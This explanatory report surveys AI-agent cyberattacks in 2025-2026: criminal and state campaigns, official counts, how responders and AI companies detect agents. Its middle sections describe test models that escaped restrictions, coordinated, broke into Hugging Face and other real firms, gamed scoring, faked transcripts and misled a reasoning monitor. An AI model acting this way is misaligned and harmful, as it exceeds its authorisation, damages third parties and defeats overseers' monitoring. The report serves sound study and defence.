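The two September statements are mostly compatible. Google and Anthropic described similar behaviour, but only Google addressed whether it amounted to a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic wrote of minimal input, not of none, while Google was referring to a whole pipeline and evidently did not count one autonomous stage as a fully autonomous pipeline. CyberInsider reports that the same September edition described agents that scanned targets, worked around failures and collected passwords by themselves, and one criminal who used agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under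 six hours.

The remaining disagreement is about what each company could see. Two months after Anthropic described the unsupervised platform that GTG-50020 used, Google announced something close to it as a first. But Google could not have read Anthropic's logs, and Riley quotes Google's September position as a statement about what the company had observed. Vanderlee's wording in November, the first example "that we identified", is limited in the same way. Headlines left out that qualifier and presented Google's first sighting as the first such attack in the world.

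Unit 42's case is harder to reconcile with Google's claim. It had been public for almost six weeks when Google said it had seen no autonomous pipeline in use, and it involved an agent that picked its targets and attacked them with no recorded human input after the first task. Exploit_agent could still count as the first autonomous attacker because it wrote its own exploits, while the agent in Zhuhai downloaded other people's and failed. But if the first autonomous attack has to be a successful one, there must be evidence that exploit_agent broke into a system automatically. Public accounts establish only that it launched exploits and that stolen data was found nearby.

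TrendAI (2026) described an agent moving through a network, a part of the intrusion that Google left out of its claim. Google made that claim in one sentence of a summary of state-backed hacking in the first half of the year, without saying how the attacker got in or who chose the victim. Together, the July and November reports cover most of an intrusion, but they describe different attackers. Nobody has published a single case in which an AI system demonstrably chose a victim, broke in, moved through the network and took the data with no person involved after the start.

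Google had already announced another first in May, the zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Each of these claims can be true, since each adds a condition that the earlier cases did not meet. Without any conditions, the first would be the Morris worm of 1988. exploit_agent is best described more narrowly than in the headlines, as the first publicly reported system that used language models to turn new patches into exploits and launch them at real websites without human approval.

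## What incident responders and national authorities have observed

Incident responders rarely have access to an attacker's server, so they have to infer from the commands in the victim's logs whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent sent them.

### How responders recognise an agent

*How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), by the security company Symantec, describes a September 2026 break-in in which the attackers apparently began using AI partway through. On 22 September the attackers typed their commands by hand. They made three typing errors in 110 actions and ran the same program five times in about 20 minutes, although security software blocked it every time.

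The next day the attackers submitted around 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script was more than ten times as long as the earlier commands, and none of the scripts contained a typing error. Several opened with comments that stated a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and corrected a previous conclusion. About ten minutes after first examining the retailer's monitoring software, the attackers had used part of it to reach a second server.

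Symantec has high confidence that AI helped, but only moderate confidence about how. It concluded that a person was copying results into an AI tool and pasting its answers back, because at least seven seconds passed between scripts and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. That is the advice level, even though AI apparently wrote most of that day's commands. However, an agent could leave a similar pattern, because a model that reasons before it acts can take seven seconds over a command and several minutes over a new plan.

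| Trace in the victim's logs | Could a conventional script leave it? | Could a person pasting in a chatbot's code leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a second or two apart | Yes | Only within one pasted script |
| Work on many systems at once | Yes | Only with a script that does it |
| A new approach after a failure | Only if its author foresaw the failure | Yes, but with pauses |
| Labelled output and long comments | Yes, if a model wrote the script | Yes |
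| Comments on this victim's earlier results | Hardly | Yes |

No single trace identifies an AI agent. Speed is the easiest trace to measure but the weakest evidence, since scanning software has worked faster than people for decades. An agent is the most likely explanation when commands arrive too quickly for a person to have typed them and also depend on what the victim's systems have just returned. Even then, the victim's logs do not show what a person approved, because approval happens on the attacker's side.

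Comments are strong evidence that a model wrote the code, but attackers do not always leave them in. At the retailer, the comments disappeared for several days and came back in a different style, perhaps because the attackers had changed models. Symantec also found links to break-ins in July and August that showed no sign of AI. The attackers may not have been using AI yet, or it may have left no traces. Agents that leave obvious traces are easier to recognise, so they are probably over-represented among the known cases.

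### Credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and digital keys in under six hours. Mandiant investigated the case, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published it in September. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers considered the case significant for the agents' speed and independence, since the techniques were not new.

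SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the attack framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, with playbooks written in advance. From the victim's cloud, the agents scanned other organisations' systems, collected credentials, fixed errors and changed the addresses their traffic came from. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first attributes the cloud break-in to the agents as well, but its later description matches SiliconANGLE's.

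The six hours cover planning, building and running the theft. They probably leave out the time spent writing the playbooks, and it is unclear whether they include the original break-in.

Much of what the agents did without the criminal was ordinary automation, since conventional software can also scan for weak systems and switch addresses. Fixing errors during the operation is better evidence of autonomy, because errors often require a person to step in. ITPro reports that the agents fixed errors "without manual intervention". CyberInsider writes only that they did not need continuous human input, so a person may have helped occasionally. The scanning and harvesting therefore ran with little or no human help after a person had gained access and set up the job. None of these accounts describes the agents using the stolen credentials to enter the owners' networks.

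According to SiliconANGLE, Google said in the same report that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use. CyberInsider limits the statement to systems that find and exploit zero-days from end to end. This narrower version is easier to reconcile with this case, in which a theft ran largely by itself using known techniques.

### A company breached in under ten hours

Unlike the broad six-hour operation, another case made public that month was a deep intrusion into a single company. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42 researchers Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), describes an extortionist whose agents mapped the company's internal network, searched its code for passwords, obtained administrators' credentials and took over its cloud AI services. The attack used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques and took less than ten hours. The researchers estimated that human operators would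 normally need around two weeks.

They wrote that the attacker had used AI to breach the network "autonomously". *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that a diagram in their report shows the attacker in a much larger role. The attacker set the goals, made the important decisions, judged which paths had worked, restarted blocked tasks and maintained the shared record that all the agents used. Under this direction, specialised agents handled reconnaissance, exploits, stolen credentials, documentation and access to further systems. The attacker also ordered the 80-page audit of the company's security that the agents left behind.

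It is less clear who gained first access. In the text, the attacker breached a public web service and then deployed the agents. In the diagram, agents map the company's public systems and test ways in, which suggests they also helped with the entry. Either way, a person who restarts blocked tasks does more than give approvals, so the attack fits directed execution better than supervised operation.

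The evidence that AI was involved is better than Cornelißen allows. Cruz and colleagues observed parallel calls to several AI models, files used to pass information between agents, and scripts that a model had probably written. Responders do not normally see an attacker's calls to a model, but they may have seen them here because the attacker had hijacked the victim's own AI services, though Unit 42 did not give that explanation. The extortionist also told Unit 42 about the agents during ransom negotiations. Cornelißen treats this statement as the only basis for the claim, and on its own it would be a weak one, since someone demanding a ransom benefits from seeming formidable.

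The comparison with two weeks is only a rough guide. This attack was about eight times as fast if the two weeks are made up of eight-hour working days (80 hours), or about 34 times as fast if work continues around the clock (336 hours). Unit 42 was comparing it with a coordinated effort by several red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack them. Such teams usually have to avoid damage and keep within agreed limits, so criminals might need less time even without AI.

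Unit 42 corrected its report after publication to make clear that the extortionist had not used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files. According to Cornelißen, several news sites kept the word "ransomware" in their headlines. Cornelißen also noticed that the attacker's attempt to plant a backdoor through the company's infrastructure code failed completely because the company's settings blocked unreviewed changes.

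### Campaigns in which people broke in first

Unit 42's later research distinguishes more clearly between what humans and AI did. Dekel and Fakterman tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises their findings. The victims included organisations in government, logistics, manufacturing and education. In every campaign, the attackers had already broken into a web application and installed a web shell before handing over to an agent.

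People set the objective and made strategic decisions, such as whether to target a payment system. The agents did the reconnaissance, collected passwords, gained higher privileges and moved to other machines. This was directed execution, although one instruction could cover several stages.

The handover from a person to the agent shows in the timing of commands. The median gap between them fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, an average of one every ten or eleven seconds. Unless it repeated many of them, it probably worked in bursts with pauses in between, perhaps while the model processed the results.

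Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 commands would take only about three hours, so a campaign's length is a poor measure of how long its agent ran unattended.

The agents also recovered from errors. One tried five ways of gaining higher privileges in turn and compiled its own code on the victim's machine when ready-made programs failed. Another moved from a Linux server to a Windows server and placed web shells in more than 40 locations there in under half an hour. These cases are fairly strong evidence that a model was choosing the steps. A conventional script could do any one of these things if its author had prepared for it, but preparing a script for an unfamiliar network with several operating systems and a cloud service is much harder.

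The traces agents leave are weaker evidence of the operator's instructions than of the agent's actions. Faisal reports that in more than half of the campaigns, the agents left notes on what they were doing and why. Unit 42 may have read some of the operators' instructions in those notes, or inferred them from sudden changes in what the agent did. If an operator's order left no trace, the resulting action would look like the agent's own decision.

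### Agents used for single steps

Many intruders use agents for one part of an attack and do the rest themselves. Google found an exposed server running a platform called Recon, whose folders suggest that it used OpenClaw, a publicly available agent. According to CyberInsider, the platform organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Checking a key requires little judgement, and a conventional script could do it too.

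Some groups are trying to use AI to connect several steps of an intrusion. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one espionage group with links to China built an automated pipeline for breaking in and the work that follows, using a tool that let it choose between Claude, Gemini and Codex. In another case, suspected Chinese spies asked Gemini to design a framework for scanning networks, but they never got it working. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing "highly-automated intrusions" with public frameworks such as ARTEX, so attackers may be moving from using AI for single steps to using it for several.

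A suspected Chinese group called UNC6508 appears to have run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept its prompts out of AI companies' logs, SiliconANGLE reported. In such a case, the victim's responders may be the only people with a chance of finding the prompts.

### The commercial interest of security companies

Security companies sell more when their customers worry about AI attacks. Unit 42's report on the ten-hour break-in lists the company's "Frontier AI Defense" service as a related product. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes a Gemini-based defence product alongside the company's November findings, which include exploit_agent.

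This affects which cases the companies publish and how they describe them, though it does not make the findings wrong. The summaries are often worded more strongly than the details. For example, Unit 42 uses the word "autonomously" above a diagram that shows a person in charge.

Some of the companies' own staff acknowledge the hype. In an interview that Unit 42 published, Andy Piazza said that market demand was helping to drive it, and that AI-assisted campaigns appeared more prominent in the media than they were in reality. He also told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare, though that may no longer be true. Symantec alone has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them from September. But its total includes the attack on the retailer, in which a person probably pasted in every script.

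### What the official counts measure

National agencies do not sell such products, and they hear from victims across their countries. Their warnings in autumn 2026 used similar words to describe quite different things.

| Authority | What it reported | What the label covers | What it shows about autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Five confirmed attacks, four successful | Agents that find weaknesses and attack on their own | Some autonomy by definition, but not what people approved |
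| Italy | Many systems compromised within hours | "Autonomous" agents directed by AI | Agents worked in parallel without human input |
| United Kingdom | A "marked rise" since September | Attacks with agentic offensive frameworks | Agents did some of the work |
| India | Unauthorised payments at financial firms | "AI-assisted" attacks of an unspecified kind | Nothing about the payments themselves |
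| United States (FBI) | Campaigns against critical infrastructure | "AI-enabled", which can mean anything from advice to unattended agents | Very little |
| Japan | 830 breach reports in 16 days | All reported unauthorised access, with or without AI | Nothing |

Switzerland's reports are the most specific. Three of the five attacks there targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two days before giving these figures, the country's cybersecurity agency wrote that the agents had succeeded in every known case. It did not say why this changed, but the simplest explanation is that someone reported a failed attack in the meantime.

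Some victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so four successes out of five do not show that AI attacks usually succeed. The agency also said that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October, though this does not measure the number of attacks.

Italy's computer security response team made the strongest official statement about autonomy. It said that in cases it had observed directly, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, adapting within seconds and running in parallel without human input. This describes unattended operation at least during the break-ins. The Hacker News' summary does not include the evidence that no person was involved, which would be hard for responders to establish from victims' logs.

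The British warning is mainly about speed and cost. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blamed the rise in AI-driven attacks on testing frameworks that attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency added that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. These statements describe technique and don't establish how autonomous the attacks were, since an attack can use old techniques and still run without human approval.

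Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, summarised the agency's warning as attackers increasingly delegating to machines. But the agency's description covers any attack that uses one of these frameworks, even if a person approves every step. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that some incidents gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people. The British cases suggest that some attackers use agents to break in and people to continue, whereas people broke in and agents continued in Unit 42's campaigns.

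The increase in attacks seems to have been sudden. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September. The NCSC may also have needed a few weeks to recognise a change that had already begun. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

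India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned that attackers had altered business records and approval arrangements at financial firms and then sent money through the normal payment process. In a separate search, it found agent frameworks at work in business, government and research, where they wrote exploits from patches and changed their methods after errors. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covers both findings, but its list of payment methods does not identify which steps AI performed. If agents chose which records to change, they took over part of making money, the stage that people handled in Anthropic's cases. If they only helped the attackers get in, people and AI divided the work much as they did in other cases.

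An earlier CERT-In advisory said that agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian financial organisations. It also reported that groups of agents ran in parallel for hours to days, which it called consistent with the tools' documented capabilities. The speed is an observation about the attacks, but the tools' documentation can only show that the agents were able to run this way, not that they did so in the campaign.

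On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning helps show how widespread such attacks are, but not how autonomous they are, because "AI-enabled" could describe both the attack on the American retailer and a system that needed no human involvement once started.

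Japan's figure is the largest, but its link to AI is the weakest. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many people suspect AI, and the timing fits the British warning. But one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, and publicity about attacks makes organisations look harder for breaches. TrendAI classed only one of the three operations it examined against Japanese organisations as AI-driven.

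## Intrusions by AI agents during the companies' own tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that its systems had been broken into. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous agent system carried out the attack from end to end. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents ran on. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

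No one had ordered the break-in. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British government have also reported cases in which models under test entered or tried to enter real outside systems without a human attacker directing them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw and asks it to write a working exploit. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a "flag". OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a very persistent research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do.

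Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access and meant each to work alone. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a message asking for help, and other agents found it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint study with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

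The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July, they combined these with previously unknown flaws in the platform's software to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, according to OpenAI's technical report. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also entered accounts on four other services.

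According to The Decoder, Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents over two and a half days. Most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had been fairly cautious and had simulated potentially destructive cloud commands instead of running them.

### Nine days to identify the intruder

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the software service and it went down. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were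 back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts. The company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

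OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert that agents were attacking its own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a group of servers. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests.

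### Why the agents attacked, and who gave permission

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said that they broke in to steal solutions. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read a paper about the test and inferred that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to hide their cheating.

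OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the intrusion could not have improved any score. OpenAI's August account describes the agents' mistake but still names looking up solutions online as a primary cause. On either explanation, the agents picked Hugging Face because they thought it might have useful material, and no person had suggested it.

Several agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and some refused to take part. One held back until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as authorisation. This was something like an approval point, except that another AI agent gave the approval. METR also identified a coordinating agent that sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods.

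### Four incidents with Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It made them public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

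All four happened in exercises built by the security company Irregular. Claude's task was to break into a machine belonging to a fictional organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration had left the internet open, so Claude could reach it without exploiting a new flaw, which OpenAI's agents had needed to do.

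| Model | How it came to a real target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its assigned target and could not quit the test | Took over a third party's machine, collected credentials, read one person's data | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
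| Mythos 5 | It published malicious code in a public software registry, hoping the fictional target would install it | Fifteen real systems ran the code, and it entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its assigned target shut down after 24 hours, so it looked for others | Broke into one company and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

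Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, compared with at most six hours in Anthropic's examples from the 2025 espionage campaign. The difference is partly because a model in a test has no operator to wait for.

Mythos 5 also recovered from a long series of failures. It settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but needed another 1,300-plus to publish the code, mostly because it could not register an account. At one point, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. No human had to help, though a human attacker would probably have published the code much faster.

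The registry's automated security removed the code within an hour, but otherwise nobody seems to have noticed the intrusions at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest one, which happened in January.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in how the model behaves. Claude had repeatedly described real systems as part of the simulation, and Anthropic accepted these descriptions as sincere. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September and now thinks that its models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

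The most serious case involved Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias against concluding that the systems were real, because the copies were answering a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 often did not raise the subject during the incident. Anthropic had also told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt evidence to the contrary.

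In a more convincing experiment, Anthropic returned the model to the moment before it committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of replies that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as it had before. It abandoned the original route completely only when a message explicitly stated that the model was dealing with the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of the replays, it looked for a simulated registry where it could publish the code.

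Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model said every time that it had no permission. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged with the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

The research model was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself, which seemed encouraging in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

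Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something and how far to trust its account of its reasoning. The company's tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. A less troubling explanation for part of the behaviour is that Claude may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure, because many of its training tasks use simulated websites. That could explain why it misread the evidence, but not why it carried on when it acknowledged that the systems might be real. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently.

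### The British test, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while testing companies' models. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. None of the attempts succeeded, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

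AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access. Out-Law reported that AISI had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It then briefed the NCSC and disabled access to the models. Of the cases with a published timeline, this is the only one in which the organisation running the test caught the activity before any outside system was compromised.

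Meta and Google have confirmed intrusions too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Complete intrusions with no operator

In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents handled everything from choosing the victim to stealing data, which they had not done in any publicly reported criminal or state attack. People at OpenAI set the task, repaired the service that the agents had misused and restarted the tests, but they did not choose the victim or approve any stage of the attack. By the usual definition, the agents operated unattended throughout.

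OpenAI can establish that the attack was autonomous because it had the agents' instructions, commands and reasoning. Hugging Face had correctly judged this from its own logs, but it did not have the tens of thousands of messages in which the agents planned and divided up the work, which OpenAI held.

Even complete logs can be misleading. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. The fakes it saw were small and were apparently tests of the method. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR was reading different records. METR's investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and so much material that they left much of the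 reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Claude's reasoning could mislead a reader, although Claude did not fake its logs. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and so the monitor classed the actions as harmless. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

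The agents also "chose" their victims in quite different ways. OpenAI's agents had a specific reason to attack Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 found its victim through a coincidence of names, and Mythos 5 had no information about the security company until the company's scanner installed the model's code. These models selected their victims in the sense that no person did, but they did not select them for the value of a break-in, as a spy or an extortionist does.

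### Offensive tasks and missing safeguards

In all the cases with detailed accounts, people had told the model to hack something. The cases therefore do not show that a model given ordinary work would start attacking companies, and they are even weaker evidence of how much control real attackers hand over. The agents also had nobody to sell data to and no ransom to negotiate, so they never reached the stages that people mostly handled themselves in criminal campaigns.

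Anthropic's instructions had also told Claude that its environment was simulated, which makes its conduct less alarming than a deliberate attack on a known outsider. OpenAI's agents have less of an excuse, since some of them continued after writing that they were attacking a third party. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI prohibited attacks on other systems or left the question open, as Anthropic did.

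The models also ran without the protections applied to customers' requests. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its current products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that running agents with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. An attacker would have to get past such protections or use an open-weight model. The attack on Hugging Face also used hundreds of agents, some with far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells, and probably few criminals could pay for that.

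### Investigations in Europe

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like these.

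## How AI companies detected the campaigns

An AI company can learn about an attacker on its platform in three ways. Its own software or staff may notice the activity, an outsider may report it, or someone else may discover the attack after the damage is done and trace it back to the platform. The companies have disclosed what first alerted them for only some of the campaigns, and they have seldom given dates.

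| Campaign | First signal | Known length of activity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean accounts, October 2024 | Automated check | None, no prompts sent | Bans on two of four accounts |
| GTG-2002, extortion | Search by staff | About a month or more | Bans, indicators for partners |
| Chinese campaign in Vietnam | Search by staff | Nine months | Extra monitoring, intelligence for authorities |
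| GTG-1002, espionage | Automated alert | Up to two weeks before detection | Ten days of bans, notices to victims, work with authorities |
| Mexican government breaches | Report from Gambit Security | One month to seven weeks | Bans by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Unknown | At least several days | Disruption, no details |
| GTG-50014, extortion | Unknown | At least three weeks | Bans, contact with authorities and victims |
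| GTG-10007, Changsha | Unknown | At least a month | Bans, extra monitoring |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | Unknown | At least four days | Disruption, no details |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | Unknown | At least a month | Disruption, no details |
| Credential theft reported by Google | Mandiant's investigation | Under six hours | Unclear |

Anthropic gave no start or detection dates for those operations, so their minimum lengths come from details of the cases, such as how long an attacker used one stolen key.

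### The alert about GTG-1002

Anthropic has given the most detail about how it caught the espionage group of 2025. According to the U.S. House transcript, Logan Graham testified that the company's detection systems include classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security staff write to recognise malicious files or text. One of these systems, which Graham did not identify, flagged the group and prompted staff to investigate immediately. When a congressman asked whether a human or software had found the attack, Graham said it was a combination.

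Anthropic wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The group had spread its work over many accounts and split it into pieces that each looked harmless. A classifier can infer little from a single network scan, because security staff run such scans every day. Scans of many unrelated organisations from linked accounts are much harder to explain innocently. But such a pattern takes time to emerge, so a short attack may end before the pattern is noticeable.

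Another congressman asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham said the group had delayed detection by dividing up its work, using a network to hide where its requests came from, and lying to Claude. The two weeks began with the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. The group may have been on the platform for longer, since it had to build its scaffolding first and presumably tested it.

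Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude for much of the data analysis. It banned accounts as it identified them, so the last ones may have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first confirmed attack. Banning accounts early warns the operators, who can open new ones before the company can recognise them, but waiting lets the attack continue. Anthropic has not published when it closed the last account or whether the group broke into anything during those ten days.

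### Evidence that an agent was at work

The investigators also had to work out whether people or software were running the attack. They relied partly on the peak rate of several requests per second, which is faster than a person could type them.

Anthropic has not published how many accounts the group used, which makes the request rate harder to interpret. No one person could send three requests per second from a single account, but 100 people with an account each could just about manage that rate, since each would send one request every 33 seconds. Nobody has suggested that the group had 100 people typing at once, so the conclusion that software sent the requests is still sound, but a rate per account would support it more directly.

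Anthropic's other evidence was that Claude read far more than it wrote, which the company took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files. In a chat, a short question usually gets a longer answer, whereas an agent sorting a stolen database might read 50,000 words and write a 200-word summary. But agents read more than they write in almost any job, because the scaffolding usually resends the model's earlier steps with each new request. The imbalance is therefore better evidence that an agent was running than of what it was reading.

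Request speed and volume don't distinguish an attack from ordinary programming, since a software company's coding agent also sends rapid requests and reads far more than it writes. To recognise an attack, an AI company needs some sign of its purpose, such as the commands, the targets or the malware. Anthropic has said that speed and volume helped to show how GTG-1002 worked, but not that either raised the first alert about the group.

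### Searches by staff and automatic bans

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it found the extortionist GTG-2002 through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators look for suspicious activity on their own initiative rather than in response to an alert. In a summary of the case, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. By then the criminal had potentially affected at least 17 organisations.

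Threat hunting also uncovered a Chinese actor who had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets, mostly as an adviser and programmer. The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. This is the longest intrusion campaign that Anthropic has disclosed, and it shows the weakness of threat hunting, which finds only what investigators decide to look for. Anthropic said it added monitoring and shared intelligence with authorities. It did not mention banning the actor, but presumably did so.

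Detection was fastest when the company already knew something about the attacker. In October 2024, a North Korean group created four accounts. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them before the group had sent any prompts, and the group then abandoned the other two. It had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already publicly linked to North Korea, which is probably how the checks recognised it. This method depends on attackers reusing addresses or domains that someone has already exposed.

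Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts but did not publish how many were detected by automated safeguards and how many by human investigations, or how long the accounts had been active before the bans. They found that the attackers with the highest risk scores were often not the most conspicuous or prolific, so a system that mainly looks for heavy use could catch many minor offenders and overlook some of the worst.

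### The unexplained detections of 2026

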